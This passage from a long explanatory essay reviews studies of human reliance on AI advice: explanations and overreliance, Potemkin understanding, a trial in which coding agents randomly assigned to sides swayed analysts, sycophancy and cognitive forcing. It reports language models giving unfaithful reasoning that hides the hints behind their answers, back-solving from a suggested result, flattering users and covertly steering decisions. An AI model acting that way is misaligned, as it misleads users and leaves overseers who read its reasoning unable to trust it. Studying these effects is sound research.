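| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, as they should. But those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it more often than the other groups did, and benefited less from what only they knew. This happened even though they had already committed to their own answers.

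The loss was only two or three percentage points, and some of it may reflect higher starting accuracy rather than lower final accuracy. Chen and colleagues also report that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when both sides had the same information, which left those groups less room to gain. The increase in agreement is a clearer result than the loss.

This experiment's results could have occurred even if the AI's reasoning was accurate. An accurate explanation still covers only the evidence the AI used, so checking it for mistakes won't remind anyone of what it leaves out, such as the fluid in the lungs that the heart-risk scores ignored.

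### When checking is cheap

Explanations can make people less likely to agree with an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

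Whether an AI's answer is worth checking depends partly on how much effort checking takes. Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in ten and a right answer earns $1. Checking every answer would then earn a person at most 10 cents more per maze on average. If solving the maze herself takes more effort than 10 cents is worth to her, she might reasonably accept the AI's answer. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it quick. For example, if the AI draws a line through the maze, anyone can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall.

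This account could explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the review is positive, so a reader who wants to check still has to read the rest. The AI's reasoning about a job candidate is also hard to verify without redoing the whole judgement. But a line drawn through a maze contains everything needed to test the answer, so a person who follows it sees why the answer is right.

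A medical explanation may be only partly checkable. A radiologist can check the claim that "the mass has grown from 8 mm to 14 mm" by measuring it on both scans, but she can't check "the texture suggests cancer" without a biopsy. If an AI gives both reasons, the checkable one may make the other seem more credible.

Another approach is to tell people when the AI tends to be wrong, without explaining its individual answers. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second, simpler program on the mistakes of an AI that predicted whether people earned more than $80,000. Some of the 272 participants learned how accurate the AI had been for similar people. This helped them judge when to trust its answers, perhaps slightly more than seeing the AI's own confidence did.

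The second program predicted the AI's mistakes only moderately well, with 66% accuracy. Even a perfect version would mainly help people decide whose answer to use.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A language model's explanation can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that the statements these models generate when asked to explain their output should not count as explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced the output. He proposes calling them "exoplanations" and sees their value in prompting people to think critically.

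This is a high standard. We don't expect a radiologist who explains a diagnosis to describe what her neurons did. For most purposes, an explanation is faithful enough if the things it names affected the answer and it leaves out no major influence. Researchers can test whether an explanation meets this lower standard by planting an influence themselves.

In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models often chose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

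Those models gave a short explanation before answering. Later "reasoning" models write much longer trains of thought, which might be expected to include more of what affects their answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

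Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The hints were also artificial, and a model's silence about one doesn't show that everything else in its reasoning was false. But a reader who saw only the reasoning would have had no way to tell which answers came from the hint. (For the same reason, people who monitor an AI by reading its reasoning can't assume that they have seen everything important.)

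Researchers can also look inside a model to find patterns of activity that seem to represent a concept, suppress them, and see whether the output changes. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

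In another case, they gave the model a hard calculation whose last step was to multiply an unknown number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the unknown number was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The internal evidence indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

This kind of evidence is better for refuting a stated reason than for confirming one. If suppressing the activity that represents a spiky edge leaves the recommendation unchanged, the edge probably wasn't the reason. If the recommendation changes, the edge played some part, but other things may have mattered more. The researchers also have to interpret what each pattern of activity represents, and they reported that their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

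How much faithfulness matters depends on what the radiologist is trying to understand. Suppose an AI flags a mass because of a label that one hospital's scanner left on the image, but writes that the mass has a spiky edge. If the edge is spiky, the radiologist can look at it, connect it with how tumours grow, and correctly understand why the mass is suspicious. The unfaithful explanation has helped her understand the patient's case but misled her about the AI, which will go on flagging harmless masses from that hospital and may miss dangerous ones from elsewhere.

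### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A radiologist who hears a colleague clearly define a "spiculated" mass (one with a spiky edge) will probably assume that the colleague can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption is unsafe when an AI gives the definition. The title refers to the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

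Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. Correct answers to a few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

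"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct one *f\**. A set of examples *S* is a keystone if a person could agree with *f\** on all of *S* only by having the correct interpretation. An AI has *Potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f\** on all of *S* but differs from it elsewhere. This is possible if an AI can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, and then passing an exam made up of the examples in *S* doesn't show that the AI understands the concept, as it would for a person.

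Researchers tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and just as often at editing one. They were wrong on roughly 28% of the questions about whether something was an example (a reported failure rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

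One objection is that many students can also recite a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition alone may be too easy a test, so they tried requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well. Models that passed this stricter test gave only modestly more reliable answers afterwards. Mancoridis and colleagues also argue that the models made mistakes no person who understood the concept would make, but they support this with examples and don't report giving people the same tasks. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, such as experts' opinions on whether an online forum post displayed a particular psychological bias.

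All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on these tasks, but the reason for caution still applies. In people, several of Hills's six abilities usually come together, so a doctor who can explain a diagnosis in her own words can probably also recognise the next case. With an AI, each ability needs its own test, so a radiologist who wants to know whether it can recognise a spiky edge should test it on examples.

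These models could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to use it. The illusion of explanatory depth is the opposite problem, in which people can use a zip but discover that they can't explain how it works. A person who judges an AI by her own experience, in which explaining is harder than doing, will therefore tend to overestimate it.

### Illusions of understanding in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists are also vulnerable to these mistakes, even though finding explanations is their job. In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research", they warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less.

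"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a scientist who gets accurate predictions from an AI overestimates how well she understands the phenomenon. A biologist might feel that she understands how proteins fold because her software predicts their shapes. In an "illusion of exploratory breadth", scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can help to test. In an "illusion of objectivity", they believe that an AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who made it. The paper draws on research about how people rely on one another's knowledge, and it doesn't measure how often these illusions occur in laboratories.

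Scientists had such illusions long before AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make the illusion worse. In one of its examples, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three results with dice was the most likely, but his explanation in words missed the true reason. The explanation would have given wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem, and nobody could have discovered this by checking his calculation.

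Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions. Every scientific explanation is incomplete because the world is so complex, and scientists who treat their theories as provisional know this. To find where an explanation fails, Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before collecting data.

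This is a good answer to anyone who treats all incomplete understanding as an illusion. A biologist who says "the software predicts the shape, and I don't know why the protein folds that way" is not mistaken about how much she understands. The answer is less reassuring for the scientists Messeri and Crockett worry about, who don't realise what they are missing. A failed prediction can correct them, but an accurate AI will rarely make one. Preregistration would reveal more if the biologist also had to record her own prediction for an altered protein, and her reasons, before she ran the software.

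## When people and an AI give the same reasons, do they share an understanding?

A manager and an AI agent might both say that a hospital should judge its new booking system by the median wait, because a few very long waits distort the average. They might both understand the point, or the manager might be repeating a sentence from the agent's memo. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a randomised trial of how often professionals adopt an agent's conclusions and reasons, even when those are chosen at random.

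### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing causes another, and they worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms that chose to join, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it.

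The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* (OBOZ.UA) gives the share of analysts who sided with their agent on each choice.

| Choice | Options | Took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
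| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences between farms, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those in the service | 81% |

The choice of measure can decide whether the service passes. Suppose farms that take the advice harvest 5% more per hectare but also spend 4% more on fertiliser and labour. Their yield per dollar then rises by only about 1%. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, so the service would pass on yield per hectare but fail on yield per dollar. Either measure can be reasonable, depending on whether the cooperative is short of land or money.

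For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

On average, analysts took their agent's side in 86% of the choices. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the main estimate compares how often analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that assigned the agent's side determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took, and half of those choices matched the agent's side by chance (72 + 14 = 86).

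Analysts who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. These switches are better evidence of influence than the overall figure, which includes analysts who had no opinion yet and had to form one. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 50.

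Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 77% and the 15% are easy to overinterpret. A specialist who defends a standard method will often give the textbook argument for it, whether or not an agent has just done so. Asked why she chose the method, she will normally give a reason for it rather than describe a conversation, so leaving out the agent doesn't mean she denies its influence. The ownership ratings are harder to explain this way. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had swayed the analysts who called the recommendation their own about as much as it had swayed the others.

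### The final recommendation

The coin also decided which recommendation each agent favoured, but this had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The main estimate of the difference was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that a simpler analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, so the trial doesn't establish that the agent's advice on the policy changed what analysts recommended. It also didn't clearly show that agents could get analysts to recommend a policy that went against their own estimates (23 percentage points, p = 0.110).

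By this stage, the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent's opinion could sway them less. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, and the coin had settled most of those. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' sides on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If the pattern holds up in another trial, the agent influenced the policy mainly through technical choices that the board would probably never discuss. An analyst could then truthfully say that she had ignored the agent's opinion of the service, even though the agent had largely determined her recommendation.

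The trial covered one task, one profession and one model. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings to measure the effect, so influence in ordinary work may be weaker. Anthropic also makes the product it tested, which is a reason to want an independent replication, although the result is not favorable to the company. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

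The agents may also have improved the work. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without an agent, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who had one. These 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But the groups weren't comparable, because people chose which to join and those without an agent had less experience on average.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

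TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up your intellectual independence. An analyst who thought two measures were about equally good, and then heard a good reason to use one of them, had every right to do so. If a colleague had given her the reason, we would say he had persuaded her. The usual definition of overreliance doesn't apply either, because it requires the AI to be wrong.

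This is a good objection to the phrase "cognitive surrender", but the coin flip limits its force. If the analysts had compared the best case for each option, the side their agent happened to favour should have mattered much less. As specialists, they could often have worked out the other case themselves. So even those who were genuinely persuaded had mostly heard the case for only one option.

Accepting half an argument can be a sensible way to save time. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins mentions research in which Griffiths and colleagues argue that staying near a starting point can be the best strategy once you account for the time and effort of further thought. That would justify an analyst in not spending long on how to weight the farms, but it is a weaker justification when the choice decides whether the service survives.

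Being open to an AI's arguments also does more harm when the options are not equally good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote a worse option. They raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of people called them helpful. The participants were not specialists judging their own field, but the result shows that finding an adviser helpful does little to protect people from being misled by it.

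Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts "were persuaded or went along", and the trial could not have settled the question. Suppose one analyst hears the case for yield per hectare, sees that it fits a cooperative with little land, and chooses that measure for this reason. Another accepts the agent's suggestion to save time, and remembers the argument when someone asks her to justify her choice. They make the same choice, give the same reason and may both feel that the decision was theirs. They differ in whether the reason came before or after the choice, and the trial did not record this.

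In other settings, psychologists have distinguished people who weigh arguments from people who rely on their source by varying the quality of the arguments. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a major final exam. Some students read strong arguments for it and others read weak ones, and the arguments supposedly came from either an expert commission or a school class. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left before it began responded mainly to their supposed source.

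A similar trial with agents would adapt the planted-error test by putting the errors in the arguments. Half of the agents would defend their side with a sound argument and half with a flawed one. If the analysts took the agent's side much less often when the argument was flawed, the argument's content must have been persuading them. If they took it about equally often, they were probably deferring to the agent.

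The new-case test could also help. Working without an agent, the analysts might next advise a cooperative with plenty of land but little money. An analyst who understood the argument for yield per hectare would see that it doesn't apply here, while one who had learned only that yield per hectare is the right measure would use it again.

The remaining tests are less useful here. In a changed-case test, a specialist could explain what would favour the other measure even if she hadn't thought about it when she made her choice. The analysts' justifications were already close to unaided explanations, which anyone who remembered the agent's argument could give. The source test would show whether an analyst knew an argument came from the agent, but she could know this and still have been persuaded by it.

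### What people think moved them

People misjudged what had influenced them long before they had AI agents. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by picking a plausible reason, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking.

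Ben Newell and David Shanks have questioned this interpretation. The shoppers may have gone from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. If so, "this pair seemed better" was a fair report of the final step, and position had its effect earlier.

Experts have made similar mistakes. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house and read a thick packet of information about it. The packets were the same except for the asking price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents valued the house at about $67,800 on average when they saw the lowest price and about $75,200 when they saw the highest. So an $18,000 difference in the asking price moved their valuations by about $7,400, or 41% as much. The valuations of business students with no experience of property moved only slightly more, but the students were more willing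 to admit that the asking price had influenced them.

The analysts' case is different because an argument, unlike a place on a table, can justify a choice. An analyst who says she chose yield per hectare because land is scarce may be telling the truth about what convinced her. But she leaves out that an agent with the opposite leaning would probably have convinced her of the opposite. Even perfect insight into her own thinking would not have revealed this, because it concerns a conversation she never had.

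Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The researchers could see more about each analyst than she could see about herself, because they could compare 50 people and knew how every coin had landed. An employer who reads one analyst's account of one project cannot make that comparison.

### How people come to share an understanding

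Two people who say the same words can check whether they mean the same thing. "Grounding in Communication" (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how. A speaker *presents* something, and the listener shows evidence of understanding it. It becomes part of their *common ground* only when they both believe the listener has understood it well enough for their purpose. Common ground is what they both take to be known between them. If they discover a misunderstanding, they *repair* it.

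Suppose a radiologist tells a surgeon that the upper mass needs a biopsy. The surgeon asks whether she means the one near the old scar. The radiologist says no, the one above it, and the surgeon marks that one on his diagram. The question revealed a possible misunderstanding, the answer corrected it, and the mark showed that the surgeon had understood the correction. A nod would have been much weaker evidence, because people also nod when they have misunderstood.

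Common ground makes later communication easier. In a 1986 experiment, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave pairs of people the same 12 abstract figures, and one partner described them so the other could put them in order. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round but only about eight by the sixth, because they could now say something like "the ice skater" where they had first needed a whole sentence.

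Hearing every word of a conversation does not guarantee understanding it. In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark had other people listen to conversations of this kind but did not let them speak. These listeners made more mistakes than the partner in the conversation, who could object or ask a question when confused. A manager who reads an agent's finished memo is in a similar position, because she has all the sentences but was not there when a question could have changed the next step.

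People who work together for longer can also develop a *shared mental model*, a similar picture of how the parts of their task fit together. John Mathieu and colleagues (2000) measured this in 56 pairs of students who flew simulated combat missions. Each student separately rated how closely parts of the task were related. Pairs with more similar ratings tended to coordinate and perform better.

Researchers could adapt this method for an analyst and an agent. Each would separately judge how much the estimate would change if fertiliser prices doubled, if the largest farms dropped out, or if the service had started a year earlier. Matching answers would be much better evidence of a shared understanding than an argument that appears in both the chat and the report. The analyst and the agent could still share a mistaken model, so someone would have to check their answers against the data. Agreement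 also wouldn't show whether the AI really understands anything.

### What language models do instead

Language models do much less of this checking than people do. Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in "Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations", compared models with people at the same points in conversations. The models asked fewer clarifying questions, gave fewer signs that they had taken in what the other person said, and tended to write as if common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences between answers seemed to be part of the cause, since it reduced such checking further. People who compare two answers may well prefer the one that gets on with the task.

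Shaikh and another group of colleagues (2025) later studied real conversations and found that models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns.

Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the instructions for a task a piece at a time, as people often do in a chat. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they got all the instructions at once. They tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, offer a solution too early and then stick to it. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may ask more questions. But if an agent assumes, without saying so, that the board cares about land rather than money, an analyst can correct the assumption only if they notice it.

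Language models can also agree too readily. The tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth is called *sycophancy*. In a paper presented in 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that models often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely questioned it. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so training on people's preferences can encourage sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

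Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but rated the answers as better.

Sycophancy undermines the step in Clark and Brennan's account where the listener gives evidence of having understood. A colleague's "yes, per hectare is the right measure" is informative because she might have said no. If a model would have agreed with either measure, the analyst learns nothing from its agreement, even if it gives three good reasons.

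The same habit can affect an agent's calculations. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs and logged their analyses, and the agents tended to pick final analyses that suited their assigned beliefs. An analyst who mentions a hunch at the start may therefore get a careful-looking analysis that supports it, although the experiment assigned beliefs directly and did not test users' passing remarks.

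In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the agents argued for a side and the analysts moved towards it. A reader can't tell from the final report whether the agents or the analysts supplied the conclusion.

Extreme cases appear to be rare. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched more than 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that AI was distorting people's beliefs or actions. According to Tech Digest, about one conversation in 1,300 showed signs of "reality distortion", and one in 6,000 showed signs that the AI had nudged someone into a decision that conflicted with their values. Neither count would probably include an analyst who accepts a reasonable argument too quickly.

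### When a judgement only looks understood

Several conditions make it easy to mistake a joint judgement for one that somebody understands. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Shown by experiment | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons are fluent | People agreed with an AI more when they saw its reasoning (Chen and colleagues), and most analysts later repeated their agent's arguments | Colleagues who hear these reasons take them as a sign of understanding |
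| Nobody recorded a judgement beforehand | Where analysts had already taken a side, the researchers could see how often the agent reversed it | Without a record, neither the analyst nor her employer would notice the reversal |
| All the arguments come from one source | The side an agent argued for, chosen at random, settled most choices of method | Shared models make separate teams in ordinary work agree in the same way |
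| People agree without checking | Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they read | The analysts in the trial also checked too little |
| Nobody tests the judgement later | None of these experiments compared judgements with and without a later test | Borrowed reasons go unnoticed until conditions change |

The single source may matter most to outsiders, who often treat agreement between separate teams as confirmation. Suppose two teams analyse the cooperative's data and have no preference on any of the four choices. They will make the same four choices about 6% of the time by chance. If each team has an agent with the same leanings and follows it on 86% of choices, this rises to 33%, even though the teams work separately.

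Messeri and Crockett warn of a broader version of this problem that they call "monocultures of knowing", in which researchers come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI (*Doing more but learning less*, 2024). This warning is also an argument rather than a measurement.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents share leanings nobody deliberately gave them. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an AI agent repeat the same statistical analysis many times. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run when asked to use the programming language R, but effects for the whole population when asked to use Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software in each language, which has nothing to do with the research question. Two teams could therefore agree because they both use Python.

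In another reanalysis, Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the statistical model. The agent did not reach that conclusion in any of its runs. Someone who saw only those runs would have found that the agent consistently treated the assumptions as sound, or at least as not worth mentioning.

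## Which ways of working keep people's own understanding in the judgement?

Some of the analysts who repeated their agent's arguments might have found their own if they had worked in a different order or seen the case for both options. Researchers have tested several such changes. Most of their experiments checked whether people became more accurate or rejected more wrong answers. Only one set of experiments, on judging the nutrients in meals, also tested what people could do afterwards without help.

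### Recording an answer first

The simplest remedy is for the radiologist to write down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

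When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, people who answered first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. Answering first took no extra time, as both groups spent a little over three minutes on an average X-ray.

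The drawback was that the radiologists revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate, and the overall figures imply that it was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. Radiologists who had answered first also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Answering first doesn't seem to help people learn from the AI either. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked 268 people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it. The last question is a simple new-case test, because someone who has learned that avocados are high in fat should be able to use that to judge another meal with avocado.

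The researchers measured learning as roughly the share of the possible improvement a person achieved. Someone who went from 60% to 70% right would score 0.25, having gained 10 of the 40 points available. People scored 0.12 on facts where they answered first and then saw the AI's answer and reason. They scored 0.16 on facts where they had no AI and learned only whether they had been right. The two scores are not reliably different. People corrected many of their answers while the AI's answer was on the screen, but they did no better on the next meal.

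### Cognitive forcing

Hospitals sometimes use checklists or compulsory pauses to interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. These are examples of *cognitive forcing*, which means arranging a decision so that people have to think before making it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI chose the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

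Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Under cognitive forcing, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three versions of cognitive forcing had similar results, so the researchers combined their results.

| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
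| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The second row resembles a planted-error test, because the ingredient the AI overlooked was visible in the picture. Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success on these meals, but they would still have done much better without the AI. It didn't improve accuracy overall, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals.

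Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, though the evidence for this is mixed. People found cognitive forcing more complex, but the differences in how much they liked and trusted the system were small enough to be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, perhaps because they were also the most inclined to copy it.

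The researchers also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who got both the removal and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the others also benefited, because both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% for people with a high need for cognition, and from 9% to 26% for the others).

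### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Yet most AI advice resembles Bluster's, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

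Miller's alternative is *evaluative AI*, which offers evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to decide. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a version for skin photographs that lets users look up the evidence on each possible diagnosis. Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, so it would suit a difficult biopsy decision better than routine screening.

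Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system around a standard measure:

weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

For example, if 60% of cancers and 10% of harmless masses had a spiky edge, the ratio would be 6 and the weight for cancer would be positive. A feature equally common in both has a weight of zero, and one more common in harmless masses has a negative weight.

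In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices.

| | Answer with evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
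| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 8 | 5 | 22 |

People who saw evidence on every option, an approach called evaluative AI, were much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than people who saw a recommendation, and they took no longer. However, they missed more of its right answers. At these rates, evaluative AI would produce fewer correct decisions than a plain recommendation whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right one.

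These people also probably weren't using more of their own understanding. Another 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw evidence on every option relied on the AI's evidence more often than the other groups did. For one expensive house, the AI's evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone in that group chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Those with evaluative AI could click to see the evidence on each side. They were no more accurate than people without AI, and took 52 seconds per stranger instead of 41. Only 63% of them opened the evidence every time.

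Afterwards, Kornowicz asked everyone how they had decided. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the strangers, such as their age or education, while people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. People with evaluative AI might therefore do worse on an unaided-explanation test, but this wasn't a fair comparison, since people without AI had little else to write about. The AI also wasn't clearly better than the participants, so it had little room to help them.

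A simpler design, showing people the AI's reason without its answer, gave the most promising result for understanding. Gajos and Mamykina tested it with 221 people in their third experiment. For example, people read that avocados are a significant source of fat and had to work out which meal contained more fat. They chose better while they could see the reason. They also improved by 0.34 on the later question, compared with 0.14 on facts where they learned only whether they had been right. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and found the same pattern. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than others (0.39 compared with 0.26).

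Le and colleagues' second group also saw evidence without an answer, and did worst. The researchers suggest that the link between the evidence and the answer was harder to see in their task. Someone who knows that avocados are fatty can work out which meal has more fat, but someone who sees that a house's age counts in favour of an unnamed price can't do much with that. So hiding the answer may help only if people can work it out from the evidence.

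Gajos and Mamykina's AI was always right, so their experiment can't show what people learn when an AI gives them a wrong reason. They also asked the later question within minutes of the earlier one, and remembering that avocados are fatty is much easier than understanding why a mass is suspicious.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

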